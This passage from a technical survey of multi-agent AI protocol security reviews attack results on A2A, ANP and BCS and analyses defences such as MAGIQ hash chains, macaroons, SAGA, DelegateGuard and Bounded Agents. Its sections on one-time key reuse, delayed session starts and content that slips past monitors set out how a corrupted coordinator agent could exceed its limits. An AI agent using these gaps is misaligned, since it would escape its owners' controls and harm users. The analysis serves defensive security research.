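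Liu and colleagues ran the tasks on A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and BCS, a coordination service from Ant Group, where several of them work. They used the models MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They recorded whether the manipulation worked where it entered and whether it then changed the outcome. They also had a model try to identify the guilty agents, first from the protocol's own logs and then from fuller records. The model's score combines how many of the agents it accused were guilty with how many of the guilty agents it found.

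| Protocol | Manipulation worked at first | Share of these that did harm | Culprit score, own logs | Culprit score, fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98–100% | 83–86% | 20% | 100% |
| ANP | 87–92% | 63–81% | 0% | 94% |
| BCS | 72–91% | 82–97% | 69% | 93% |

The ranges cover the three models, and each figure is an average over five types of manipulation. The results behind these averages vary widely. On ANP, content that overstated its sender's authority got through 89% to 97% of the time, but only 7% to 19% of these cases did harm, probably because later agents checked the content or refused to rely on it. On BCS, manipulated routing worked only 48% to 67% of the time but then always did harm. A test that measured only whether the manipulation worked would rank these two risks in the wrong order.

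The culprit scores show that signatures and logs of single messages can establish little about a whole session. A2A's logs record what each agent advertised and sent, but they don't fully record why the coordinator chose an agent, who first relied on its answer and what changed as a result. The fuller records link these steps. BCS did better with its own logs because a central service already records which agents belong to a session and where messages go.

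Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks an agent's identity, a message's route and the authority of its content before another agent uses it. On finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced the average success rate of the first step from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of successes that did harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. If we multiply the two rates for each protocol and type of manipulation, then average the results, harmful outcomes fall from roughly 58% to 16% of completed tasks. But the guard also reduced the share of task pairs that ran to the end from 99.8% to 95.1%, and to 76.7% for false claims about an agent's abilities on BCS.

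The results have two main weaknesses. The model that ran the agents also judged some of the outcomes, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. The tests also never included more than one hostile agent, so colluding agents might do more damage than these figures show.

### Properties in current protocols

The table below compares A2A 1.0, MCP and ANP. "Specified" means the specification requires a protection, "optional" means it allows or recommends one, and "absent" means it has no such rule. The MCP entries draw mainly on Zheng and Zhang's analysis. A major revision of MCP was under review in mid-2026. The ANP entries draw on Liu and colleagues and on *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), which describes ANP's decentralised identities and end-to-end encryption. Zheng and Zhang use a different full name for ANP, so their findings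 on it may concern another protocol.

| Property | A2A | MCP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Specified for the immediate sender; signed Agent Cards optional | Optional | Specified |
| Confidentiality in transit | Specified | Specified | Specified |
| Confidentiality between receivers | Absent | User's consent optional | Absent |
| Integrity and order | Order specified within a task; detection of repeats optional | Integrity specified in transit | Integrity specified in transit |
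| Authorisation | Specified for each operation; limits on delegation absent | User's consent optional | Largely absent |
| Limits on the whole session | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Consistency of shared facts | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Attribution | Absent beyond the immediate sender | Logs optional | Absent beyond the immediate sender |
| Orderly completion | Specified for single tasks; absent for several together | Absent for several tasks together | Absent for several tasks together |

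## How can a limit on the whole session be enforced when no receiver sees the others?

The owner can divide the limit before the session starts and sign the division, so each receiver can check its own share without contacting the others. MAGIQ does this for the number of messages. If the consultant allows the coordinator 40 messages for the trip, one signature covers all of them, and each receiver stops when its share runs out. This works well under a fixed plan but less well when the coordinator chooses receivers along the way. It also doesn't enforce a total time limit against a corrupted coordinator.

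### A shared counter or fixed shares

An alternative is a shared counter. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, deducts whatever a subagent spends from its parent's budget as well, so the whole group can't spend more than the top agent's limit. A shared counter wastes none of the budget, but an agent has to contact it before every action, and whoever runs it can watch the session's activity.

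If the agents can't reach a common counter, giving each of them a copy doesn't enforce the limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two agents that each read a remaining balance of one, find it sufficient, and spend it. When their records are merged, the balance may show a plausible zero, although the agents have spent two units. Zhu and Wang prove that agents cut off from each other can safely keep spending only if each was given an exclusive share of the budget in advance.

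A ceiling for each receiver isn't enough either, because the ceilings can add up to more than the session's limit, as the limits of 1,700 and 1,100 dollars did for a trip that could cost at most 2,500. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, puts a budget in each permission token but leaves enforcing the total to the software that runs the agents. Someone other than the coordinator has to make sure that the ceilings together don't exceed the total.

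### Counting messages with a hash chain

MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. The coordinator chooses a starting value *s*₀ and applies a hash function *H* repeatedly:

*sᵢ* = *H*(*sᵢ*₋₁), for *i* = 1, …, *n*.

The coordinator publishes only the final value, *sₙ*, and reveals the others in reverse order, one per message. In a chain of ten, the first message contains *s*₉, the second *s*₈ and the tenth *s*₀. The receiver hashes each new value and checks that the result matches the previously revealed value. It can't work out the next value, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a known output. After *s*₀, the coordinator has no values left.

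If the owner signs *s*₁₀ together with the number 10, one signature authorises ten messages. Rivest and Shamir, in *PayWord and MicroMint*, used such chains in 1996 for one-cent payments on the web. They chose hashing because a typical workstation could compute about 20,000 hashes per second but only two signatures. Their customers make a separate chain for each seller, and a broker settles the accounts at the end of the day. The broker may refuse to pay if a customer's total over all sellers exceeds a limit, but by then the sellers have delivered. For the trip, the limit has to take effect before the receivers act.

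### Tying each chain to one receiver

A single hash chain of 40 wouldn't work for the whole trip. Suppose the flight agent has received *s*₃₉ to *s*₃₀, and the coordinator sends *s*₂₉ to the hotel agent. The hotel agent can hash this value 11 times to reach *s*₄₀, but it can't tell which values in between the coordinator has already used. A corrupted coordinator could also send *s*₂₉ to the calendar agent, and neither receiver would notice.

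Avizheh and colleagues therefore use several chains and include more information in each step:

*sᵢ* = *H*(*sᵢ*₋₁, *i*, session, receiver).

The receiver's identity stops the coordinator from using the chain with anyone else, and the session identifier ties it to one pairwise session. The position *i* lets the receiver track how much of the chain is left. All chains have the same length *n*, so *m* chains allow *n* × *m* messages in total. The coordinator may assign more than one chain to the same receiver.

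### One signature for all the chains

The owner could sign the final value of every chain separately. MAGIQ instead combines the final values in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets one short value stand for a whole list. The consultant's 40 messages become four chains of ten, two for the flight agent and one each for the hotel and calendar agents. Call their final values *F*₁, *F*₂, *K* and *C*. The coordinator sends these to the consultant's own software, which hashes each of them, then hashes the results in pairs:

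- *a*₁ = *H*(*F*₁), *a*₂ = *H*(*F*₂), *a*₃ = *H*(*K*), *a*₄ = *H*(*C*)
- *b*₁ = *H*(*a*₁, *a*₂), *b*₂ = *H*(*a*₃, *a*₄)
- *R* = *H*(*b*₁, *b*₂)

The software signs the root *R* together with the chain length, 10. To prove that the hotel agent's chain belongs to the tree, the coordinator sends *K* and two hashes, *a*₄ and *b*₁. The hotel agent computes *a*₃ from *K*, then *b*₂ from *a*₃ and *a*₄, then *R* from *b*₁ and *b*₂. If the result matches the signed root, *K* was in the tree. With SHA-256, the two hashes take 64 bytes. The proof grows by one hash each time the number of chains doubles, so a tree of 1,024 chains needs ten hashes.

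The consultant's software builds the tree, so it controls how many chains there are, but it signs only the root and the chain length. A corrupted coordinator could submit two hashes joined together as if they were one final value. It could later attach two chains at that point instead of one, each with a three-hash proof. The software can prevent this by accepting only final values of the correct length. If it also signed the number of chains, receivers could reject any proof that is too long.

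### What each receiver checks

Before the coordinator contacts the hotel agent, it asks the registry for permission. The registry checks both owners' contact lists and the number of sessions they still allow between these two agents, then signs its approval. When the session opens, the hotel agent makes five checks:

1. The registry has signed this coordinator's permission to contact it.
2. The coordinator has signed the opening message.
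3. The consultant has signed *R* and the chain length.
4. The Merkle proof leads from *K* to *R*.
5. The first revealed value fits, so *H*(*s*₉, 10, session, hotel agent) = *K*.

The hotel agent then sets a counter to ten, subtracts one for the opening message and starts its own time limit. It answers with the final value of a second chain, signed by the booking company, that limits the hotel agent's replies. The session ends when either side reaches its limit. If the booking company allows six messages, the session ends after six in each direction, even though the consultant allowed ten.

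The two agents also derive a shared secret key from random numbers that each contributes. Every later message carries the next chain value and an HMAC, a short code that only someone with the key can compute. The receiver checks the code, the chain value, its counter and the time. It doesn't need another signature or have to contact the consultant, the registry or the other receivers.

### An eleventh message to the hotel agent

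Suppose the coordinator has sent the hotel agent ten messages, including the opening one, and now wants to ask for a cheaper room. The tenth message revealed *s*₀, and the hotel agent's counter is at zero, so an honest coordinator sends it no more messages.

A corrupted coordinator could repeat an old value, but that value wouldn't hash to *s*₀, and inventing one that would is infeasible. The coordinator could also try the second flight chain, but every step of that chain contains the flight agent's identity, so the fifth check fails. A newly made chain for the hotel agent would pass the fifth check but fail the fourth, because the chain isn't in the tree. The hotel agent therefore reports that the limit is exhausted and closes the connection.

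It does this even if the calendar agent has received only two of its ten messages. Zhu and Wang describe this waste as a general drawback of fixed shares. Shorter chains reduce it a little. With 20 chains of two messages, the coordinator could match each receiver's share more closely to the plan, but each proof would need five hashes. The shares would still be final once the consultant had signed. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that lets agents transfer unused shares, but the agents must coordinate and trust the software that keeps the accounts. The consultant could also sign a second tree, which would at least give them a chance to ask why the hotel agent needs more messages.

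### One-time signatures for dynamic plans

A coordinator with a dynamic plan doesn't know its receivers at the start, so it can't make chains that contain their identities. It could ask the consultant for a new signature each time it picks a receiver, but Avizheh and colleagues consider this inefficient and use one-time signatures instead.

In the simplest one-time scheme, the signer prepares two secret numbers for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hash of each number. To sign, it reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. If it signs a second message with the same key, it reveals more of the numbers, and an attacker may be able to combine numbers from both signatures to sign a third message.

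For the trip, the consultant's software creates four one-time key pairs and builds the Merkle tree over the four public keys. It signs the root and the chain length as before, and gives the coordinator the four private keys. When the coordinator picks a hotel agent, it makes a chain for that agent and signs the chain's final value with an unused key. The hotel agent checks the consultant's signature, the Merkle proof for the public key, the one-time signature and the first revealed value. The coordinator can now choose any receiver at any time without asking the consultant again.

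But the total now depends on the coordinator using each key only once. Avizheh and colleagues assume that secure record-keeping prevents reuse, but a corrupted coordinator has no reason to keep honest records. It can use the same key to sign one chain for the hotel agent and another for the flight agent. Both receivers will accept their chains because neither sees the other's signature. By reusing all four keys with each of 100 receivers, the coordinator could send 4,000 messages instead of 40. Only the contact lists and the registry's limits on the number of sessions would still limit it.

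Zhu and Wang's result explains why this is hard to avoid. An unassigned key is a shared balance, and receivers that can't communicate can't tell whether another receiver has already accepted it. The coordinator already has to contact the registry before every pairwise session, so it could also submit the one-time key it intends to use, and the registry could refuse any key that had been submitted before. However, this would reveal to the registry which sessions belong to the same task. Alternatively, the consultant could keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware that deletes each one after use.

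### The theorem and its limits

Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ secure under universal composability, which compares a protocol with an ideal version run by a trusted party. They show that MAGIQ achieves the ideal versions of four services: registration, permission to make contact, the pairwise session and the one-to-many session. The proof assumes unforgeable signatures, secure connections, reliable certificates and a common clock. It also treats hash functions as random oracles, imaginary functions that anyone can query and that return a random answer to each new input.

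The theorem covers only agents corrupted before the session starts, so it doesn't apply if an attacker takes over the coordinator halfway through. The chains probably still help, because the attacker gets only the unspent values and needs the consultant's signature for more. This requires that the coordinator can't access the signing software. Avizheh and colleagues assume trusted hardware protects it. In their experiments, owners and their agents ran on the same device.

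The model for one-to-many sessions also covers only one hop. If the hotel agent passes the payment to another agent, the messages between those two don't count towards the consultant's 40.

The registry has to be honest as well. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) points out that the registry in SAGA both keeps the records and enforces the contact policies. MAGIQ's registry does both too, so a dishonest one could approve forbidden contacts or refuse permitted ones. It probably couldn't raise the message total under a fixed plan, because that total depends on the consultant's signature, and a separate authority certifies the consultant's key.

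Avizheh and colleagues give no guarantee for a pairwise session between two corrupted agents. This matters little by itself, since two such agents could communicate outside MAGIQ. A bigger problem is that the proof for one-to-many sessions covers a corrupted coordinator and corrupted receivers only as separate cases. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who controls both the coordinator and the hotel agent while the flight and calendar agents are honest. The two honest agents would still enforce their own shares because of the checks they make, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

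The ideal version has another weakness in that it lets an attacker who controls an agent replace that agent's limits, which for a coordinator include the session totals. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a corrupted coordinator stays within the consultant's 40 messages. For fixed plans, a simpler argument guarantees this. Each honest receiver accepts only chains in the signed tree, the tree contains four chains if the software has checked the final values, and no chain works for two receivers. For the theorem of Avizheh and colleagues to cover this, the ideal version would have to keep the owner's limits fixed.

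Avizheh and colleagues state that MAGIQ also does not guarantee that a corrupted coordinator will do the task correctly. Such a coordinator can book a room for the wrong week using ten valid messages.

Avizheh and colleagues also leave several detailed proof steps, and the complete proof for dynamic plans, to a longer version of the paper. Their proof models the hash function as a random oracle that answers one ordinary query at a time. A quantum computer could evaluate a real hash function on many inputs in superposition, and proofs against quantum attackers usually have to allow for this.

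### The total time limit

MAGIQ also lets the consultant limit how long the whole session may last. Suppose the session starts at 9:00 and may last two hours, and the booking company allows 30 minutes for any session with its hotel agent. A corrupted coordinator books the flight at 9:00 and waits until 17:00 to contact the hotel agent. The hotel agent starts its own clock at 17:00 and accepts messages until 17:30, although the whole session should have ended by 11:00.

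The hotel agent receives nothing that shows the session should have ended at 11:00. The consultant's signature covers the root and the chain length but no deadline. The opening message states a time limit, but only the coordinator signed it. In MAGIQ, only the coordinator checks the total time, which it does before each new request. The receivers can limit how long their own sessions last, but not how late those sessions begin.

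To limit the whole session, the consultant could sign an end time together with the root, and every receiver could compare it with the clock. This would need no further communication, because MAGIQ already assumes that all agents share a reliable clock.

A signed end time would also help prevent reuse of a chain. A corrupted coordinator might contact the hotel agent again with an old session identifier and chain, and the hotel agent would detect this only if it had stored them. The registry's approval contains a number that receivers should accept only once, but the approval isn't tied to a particular chain. Rivest and Shamir had the same problem, and required sellers to store each customer's signed commitment until it expired at the end of the day. Receivers in MAGIQ have no such expiry date, so they would have to keep records of old sessions indefinitely.

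### The starting value of a chain

A hash chain is normally secret until its owner spends it, which requires a secret starting value. Avizheh and colleagues derive this value with a pseudorandom function (PRF), whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't have its secret key. But the formula they print has no key:

*s*₀ = PRF(session, coordinator, receiver, chain number).

When a chain runs out, the receiver computes *s*₀ from these inputs and compares it with the last value it received. But it could also compute *s*₀ at the start, and from that the entire chain, before the coordinator has used any of it.

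This doesn't break the message limit. The coordinator always knows its own chains, and the receiver stops it by counting messages. An outsider who computed the values would still lack the session key. But the hotel agent could produce every value itself, so the values wouldn't prove to anyone else that the coordinator had sent ten messages. This weakens MAGIQ's claim to attribute messages to their senders.

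The hotel agent's Merkle proof could also compromise privacy, because it includes *a*₄, the hash of the final value of the calendar agent's chain. If the hotel agent learned or guessed the calendar session's identifier, it could compute this hash for various agents and find out which of them was taking part in the trip.

The missing key may be a slip in the notation, because Avizheh and colleagues define the function with a key elsewhere. But if the function has a key, the receiver can make the final comparison only if the coordinator discloses it, and disclosing a key shared by several chains would expose the chains still in use. The proof doesn't resolve this, since it treats the function as a random oracle that anyone can query. A safer design would choose *s*₀ at random, as Rivest and Shamir do, and omit the final comparison, since the position numbers and the counter already show where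 the chain ends.

### Costs

Avizheh and colleagues compared MAGIQ with SAGA, the earlier design by Syros and colleagues. The first two rows of the table are one-time costs.

| Cost | MAGIQ | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an owner (owner's computing time) | 36.2 s | 0.002 s |
| Registering an agent (owner's computing time) | 36.0 s | 0.015 s |
| Data to set up one pairwise session | 88.65 KB | 2.12 KB |
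| Data per request | 0.56 KB | 0.59 KB |
| Sender's computing time per request | 0.03 ms | 1.44 ms |

Setting up a session takes about 42 times as much data in MAGIQ as in SAGA, mostly because MAGIQ's quantum-resistant certificates and signatures are large. The setup data comes to about 266 KB for the trip's three receivers, roughly the size of a photo on a web page, and would be about 27 MB for 300. Individual messages take less computation than in SAGA because a hash replaces more demanding operations.

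The coordinator uses 8.11 ms of computing time per receiver: 4.10 ms to get and check the registry's response and 4.01 ms to open the session. That is about 24 ms for the trip's three receivers and 2.4 seconds for 300. Avizheh and colleagues calculated the computing time for up to 15 receivers from measurements of single sessions, so their figures may leave out delays that appear only when many sessions run at once.

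In full tasks with three agents (a coordinator in Europe and two receivers in Asia, with the registry on the US west coast), MAGIQ added 0.336 seconds. With two agents, it added 0.176 seconds. By the paper's formula, cryptography accounts for about 0.02 seconds of the two-agent figure, and the rest is the round trip to the registry. The language models took between 10 and 67 seconds for the three-agent tasks, so MAGIQ added at most 3.2% to that time. That maximum may be too high, because it comes from a writing task for which the paper gives the same model time, 10.421 seconds, with two agents and with three, which could be a copying error. In the other eight tests, the share was at most 1.4%.

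An owner can reduce the setup time per message by allowing more messages in each session. With ten messages per session, the overhead falls below 40 ms per message. But as with SAGA's access tokens, a larger allowance gives a hijacked agent more messages to misuse before it has to contact the registry again.

### Why MAGIQ uses quantum-resistant cryptography

MAGIQ's owners and agents sign with XMSS, a signature scheme built from hash functions, to protect against quantum computers. If MAGIQ used today's common public-key signatures, an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge the consultant's signature on the root and grant the coordinator any number of messages. Quantum computers also weaken hash functions somewhat, but longer outputs can make up for the loss.

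XMSS combines many one-time keys, and its practical drawback is that the signer has to keep track of which ones it has used. Restoring an agent from an old backup could make it reuse a key. Computing all the keys in advance also takes up most of the 36 seconds at registration.

Besides hash functions, MAGIQ uses ML-KEM and ML-DSA for its encrypted connections. These are two of NIST's post-quantum standards, and they rely on a different kind of mathematics. Moving to such methods became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They reported none in NIST's post-quantum standards and said they would move their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027.

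### What counting messages cannot limit

A limit of 40 messages protects receivers from being flooded and gives an attacker fewer attempts, but it doesn't limit the harm one message can do. A single message can make the calendar agent delete every appointment or send the consultant's whole diary to the hotel agent.

The number of messages is also a poor measure of cost. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 reported cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026. A retry loop can cost thousands of dollars, and a receiver could run one while answering a single message. Some models also produce hidden reasoning that the provider bills for and that a cap on answer length doesn't limit. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the collection doesn't show how common they are.

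In 11 of the cases, agents working in parallel drew on the same budget without proper coordination. When Khan reproduced this mistake, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent with any of three properly coordinated budgets. Dividing a limit among agents is therefore useful even when none of them is hostile.

Other designs count quantities more closely tied to the harm. *FactGate* (2026) counts the data that agents obtain from a database, and keeps one total for a task and everything delegated from it. If two agents request the same fact, it counts only once. *Bounded Agents* (2026) caps irreversible actions, computing cost and the total damage that a chain of delegation could do, and infrastructure outside the agents tracks these limits. Both designs need the kind of shared record that MAGIQ avoids for messages.

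The coordinator could also use hash chains to count money. In Rivest and Shamir's scheme, each value is worth one cent and a customer can skip values to make a larger payment, so revealing the fifth value after the first pays four cents. If each value were worth ten dollars, the consultant's 2,500 dollars would make 25 chains of ten values, with 17 chains for the flight agent and eight for the hotel agent. The coordinator would pay 780 dollars for the room with seven full chains and eight values from the eighth. The hotel agent could verify the payment without knowing the fare, but the coordinator couldn't use money left over from the flight for a better room.

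Lost replies make spending limits harder to enforce. In an example by Zhu and Wang, an owner allows two payments, one by each of two agents. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its payment order but never gets a reply, so the software treats the order as failed and gives the allowance to the second agent, which pays again. Then the first agent's payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments instead of two. To avoid this, the software has to keep the allowance reserved until there is proof that the payment didn't happen and no longer can. With hash chains, the allowance also stays committed, because the coordinator can't take back a value it has revealed. But this means that a hotel agent can accept 780 dollars' worth of values and book nothing. Rivest and Shamir accepted that risk because their customers would usually lose only a cent.

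## How should permissions be divided among receivers?

Each receiver should get only the permissions its subtask needs, for only as long as it needs them, and software outside the language models should enforce these limits. For example, a corrupted hotel agent could then misuse the hotel booking, but it couldn't read the user's diary or cancel the flight. Common agent frameworks don't do this by default. Even with these limits, a receiver can use a permitted action for the wrong purpose or pass on data it was allowed to read.

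### The confused deputy

A coordinator that fetches the consultant's appointments because the hotel agent asked for them is a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system also let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output.

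The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority it was using. Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, which they didn't have.

This works less well for a coordinator. A programmer can make a compiler use the customer's capability for the customer's output. But a language model chooses among its capabilities after reading text from every receiver, so it may still use the consultant's diary capability to answer the hotel agent. It is safer to give each agent only the permissions it needs. The coordinator needs some access to the diary, but the hotel and flight agents need none.

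### Shared and narrowed credentials

The easiest way to set up the trip is to give every receiver the coordinator's passwords and access tokens. The table compares what an attacker who corrupts the hotel agent could do under that arrangement and under one in which each receiver has its own narrow credentials.

| Target | Shared credentials | Narrowed credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | Read, change or delete every appointment | No access |
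| Flight | Cancel it or read the passport details | No access |
| Payment card | Spend up to the card's limit | Pay the booking company up to 780 dollars |
| Hotel | Book the wrong room | Book the wrong room |

Sharing permissions also gives an attacker more ways to get them. If each receiver has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the attacker gets all the shared permissions about 3% of the time with three receivers and 63% with 100.

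Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A corrupted subagent could take all 8,100 actions with shared credentials, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed ones. The size of this gap means little because they chose how many actions the system had. Their more useful point is that with narrowed credentials, the damage depends on the subtask and doesn't grow with the size of the system.

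The widely used frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. These requirements include narrowing permissions at each delegation and checking actions outside the model. MCP's defaults did somewhat better because its tokens are short-lived and work on only one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested only LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification. They work for a company that sells access controls for agents, but they cite a separate audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits. None of the three frameworks is presented as managing permissions, so developers have to add permission controls themselves. Many apparently don't even add a login. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, which found that over 40%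 offered tools to anyone.

### Tokens that holders can only narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Each restriction is called a caveat.

Suppose the service that stores the diary wants to give the coordinator a token. It has a secret key *K* and picks a random identifier *N*. With HMAC, the keyed code that MAGIQ also uses, it computes

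*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *N*)

and sends the coordinator *N* and *t*₀. The coordinator then makes a narrower token for the calendar agent by adding two caveats, each time using the latest code as the key:

- *c*₁ = "list free days only", *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)
- *c*₂ = "1 to 14 March 2027 only", *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, *c*₂)

The calendar agent receives *N*, both caveats and *t*₂. It can add a third caveat, using *t*₂ as the key. But to remove *c*₂ it would need *t*₁, which it can't compute from *t*₂. When the agent sends a request, the diary service recomputes the codes from *K*, compares the last one with *t*₂ and checks the request against both caveats. If a poisoned invitation makes the calendar agent try to delete appointments, the service refuses the request. For the final subtask, the coordinator makes a different token that allows only new entries from 2 to 6 March.

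A caveat can set an expiry time or require proof from a third party, such as the bank's confirmation that the consultant approved a payment.

Macaroons have two main weaknesses. A thief can use a stolen macaroon unless a caveat ties it to a particular holder or place. Only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires *K*. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version without the second weakness, but concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older certificate systems are speed and ease of adoption.

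#### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" buttons. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another at an authorization server. The new token can record a chain of parties, so the diary service could see that the calendar agent acts for the coordinator, which acts for the consultant. But *Bounded Agents* points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce the permissions passed along it, so the server may issue the calendar agent a token as powerful as the coordinator's.

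An exchange requires contacting a server for every delegation, so the server is notified of each one and can refuse it. Macaroons don't require this contact, so the calendar agent could pass its token to another agent without the consultant finding out.

Dantuluri and Sundi combine the two ideas in a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. At each delegation, the broker issues a token that allows less than the previous one, expires soon and works only with the receiver's own identity credentials. Every tool call passes through the broker. In tests, the broker blocked all 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. The second result is weak evidence of security because a valid token is practically impossible to guess. An attacker who steals both the token and the credentials can still use them. The broker takes about 2.6 microseconds per decision.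 The tests didn't include a live language model.

### Access tokens in SAGA

Macaroons limit what an agent may do at a service, while the tokens in SAGA, the design by Syros and colleagues, control whether and how often one agent may contact another. Each owner gives the registry a contact policy that sets the number of one-time keys for each permitted contact. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. For example, the booking company could allow 10 keys for any coordinator from a certain firm but 15 for the consultant's coordinator.

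A session then works as follows:

1. The coordinator asks the registry for access to the hotel agent. The registry checks the policy, hands over a one-time public key that the booking company uploaded earlier, and reduces the coordinator's remaining keys from 15 to 14.
2. The coordinator presents this key to the hotel agent. Both then compute the same secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own private key with the other's public key.
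3. The hotel agent creates a token with a random number, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the coordinator's public key. It encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it.
4. The coordinator attaches the token to each request. The hotel agent checks that it issued the token to this coordinator, that the token hasn't expired and that some requests are left.
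5. Once the time or the requests run out, the hotel agent refuses further requests. The coordinator has to get another one-time key.

With 15 keys and ten requests per token, the coordinator can make 150 requests before the booking company has to allow more. In tests with ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight attacks. It stopped seven, including attempts to use an expired token, to use another agent's token and to contact an agent whose policy didn't allow it. In the eighth, a hostile agent used its own valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long this lasted.

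The token's fields don't restrict which data or actions the coordinator may ask for. A hijacked coordinator with a valid token can therefore ask the calendar agent for the whole diary. The tokens also protect only the agent receiving the request, so they don't stop the hotel agent from asking about appointments in its answer. The trip would need something like macaroons as well as SAGA.

### Limits on purposes and destinations

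In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), each permission names its holder, the purpose of the subtask, the kinds of data, the operations allowed, the destinations where the data may go, and how many times the holder's authority may be passed on. An agent that delegates can grant only data, operations and destinations that its own permission includes. The new permission's purpose must fall within the original purpose, and it must allow fewer further delegations.

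For the trip, the calendar agent's first grant could let it share free days with only the coordinator, for the purpose "Lisbon trip/dates". A monitor outside the model checks each action against the grant.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this on five office workflows with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and the agents still completed all 45 harmless runs. All nine leaks came from a code review task that required the agent to write a comment outsiders could read.

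They prove that a monitor that doesn't look at the content can't close that gap. A harmless comment and one containing a secret can have the same author, purpose and destination, so the monitor has to allow both or block both. In a related test, a filter that did look at the content stopped every leak, but it let agents complete only 20% of harmless tasks.

A plain list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard in that test: both leaked in 20% of attacked runs. In other cases, the grants blocked all ten attempts to act after the user had cancelled the task or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list allowed all ten.

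Everything also depends on whoever writes the grants. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

### Forbidden combinations of actions

Two permissions can be harmless separately and dangerous together, such as reading confidential documents and sending emails to outsiders. *Bounded Agents* therefore describes an agent's scope by four sets: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D* and forbidden pairs of actions *X*. When an agent with scope *S*₁ delegates to a receiver whose role allows *S*₂, the receiver's scope is

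(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The receiver gets only what both scopes permit, and every prohibition from either one applies. If a session includes one action of a forbidden pair, a gateway outside the model refuses the other. Before each action, the gateway checks six things:

- the agent's identity
- its scope, including forbidden pairs and budgets
- whether the request belongs to this session
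- whether a high-impact action has approval
- whether the log is working
- whether the action fits the declared task

*Bounded Agents* proves two theorems about this design. The first is that the resources within an agent's reach never grow from one delegation to the next. They may stay the same, so a coordinator that passes on everything also satisfies the theorem. The second is that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden outcome, provided that every such outcome requires at least one listed pair and the gateway checks actions one at a time. In one set of tests, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

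The trip shows why such lists are hard to write. The coordinator has to read the diary and then send dates to an outside company, which looks like the forbidden combination. The consultant would have to separate "read free days" from "read appointments" and forbid outside messages only together with "read appointments".

*Bounded Agents* inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each run so that the results would not depend on how well the model resists attacks. The first three rows of the table come from AgentDojo, a test of agents in office work, banking, travel and team chat. The last row comes from InjecAgent, a test with ready-made attack cases.

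| Attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to the attacker | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| A single harmful action | 100% | 60.4% |

The design also blocked some legitimate work. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. The effect was smallest for travel tasks, where agents completed 59.8% without the design, 60.0% with the design and approvals, and 55.7% with the design but no approvals. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% when nobody approved actions.

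The attacks came after the agent's first legitimate step and didn't adapt to refusals over many turns, so a patient attacker may do better than the table suggests. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in the next, because the gateway starts a new record for each session.

### When a receiver delegates further

Suppose the hotel agent delegates the payment to a payment agent. The hotel agent is now a coordinator for that part of the trip, and the consultant may not know that the payment agent exists. DelegateGuard and *Bounded Agents* limit the depth of delegation. A limit of one would allow the payment agent but stop it from passing the work to anyone else. In SAGA, the payment agent's token would contain only the hotel agent's key, so it wouldn't show that the consultant had started the task.

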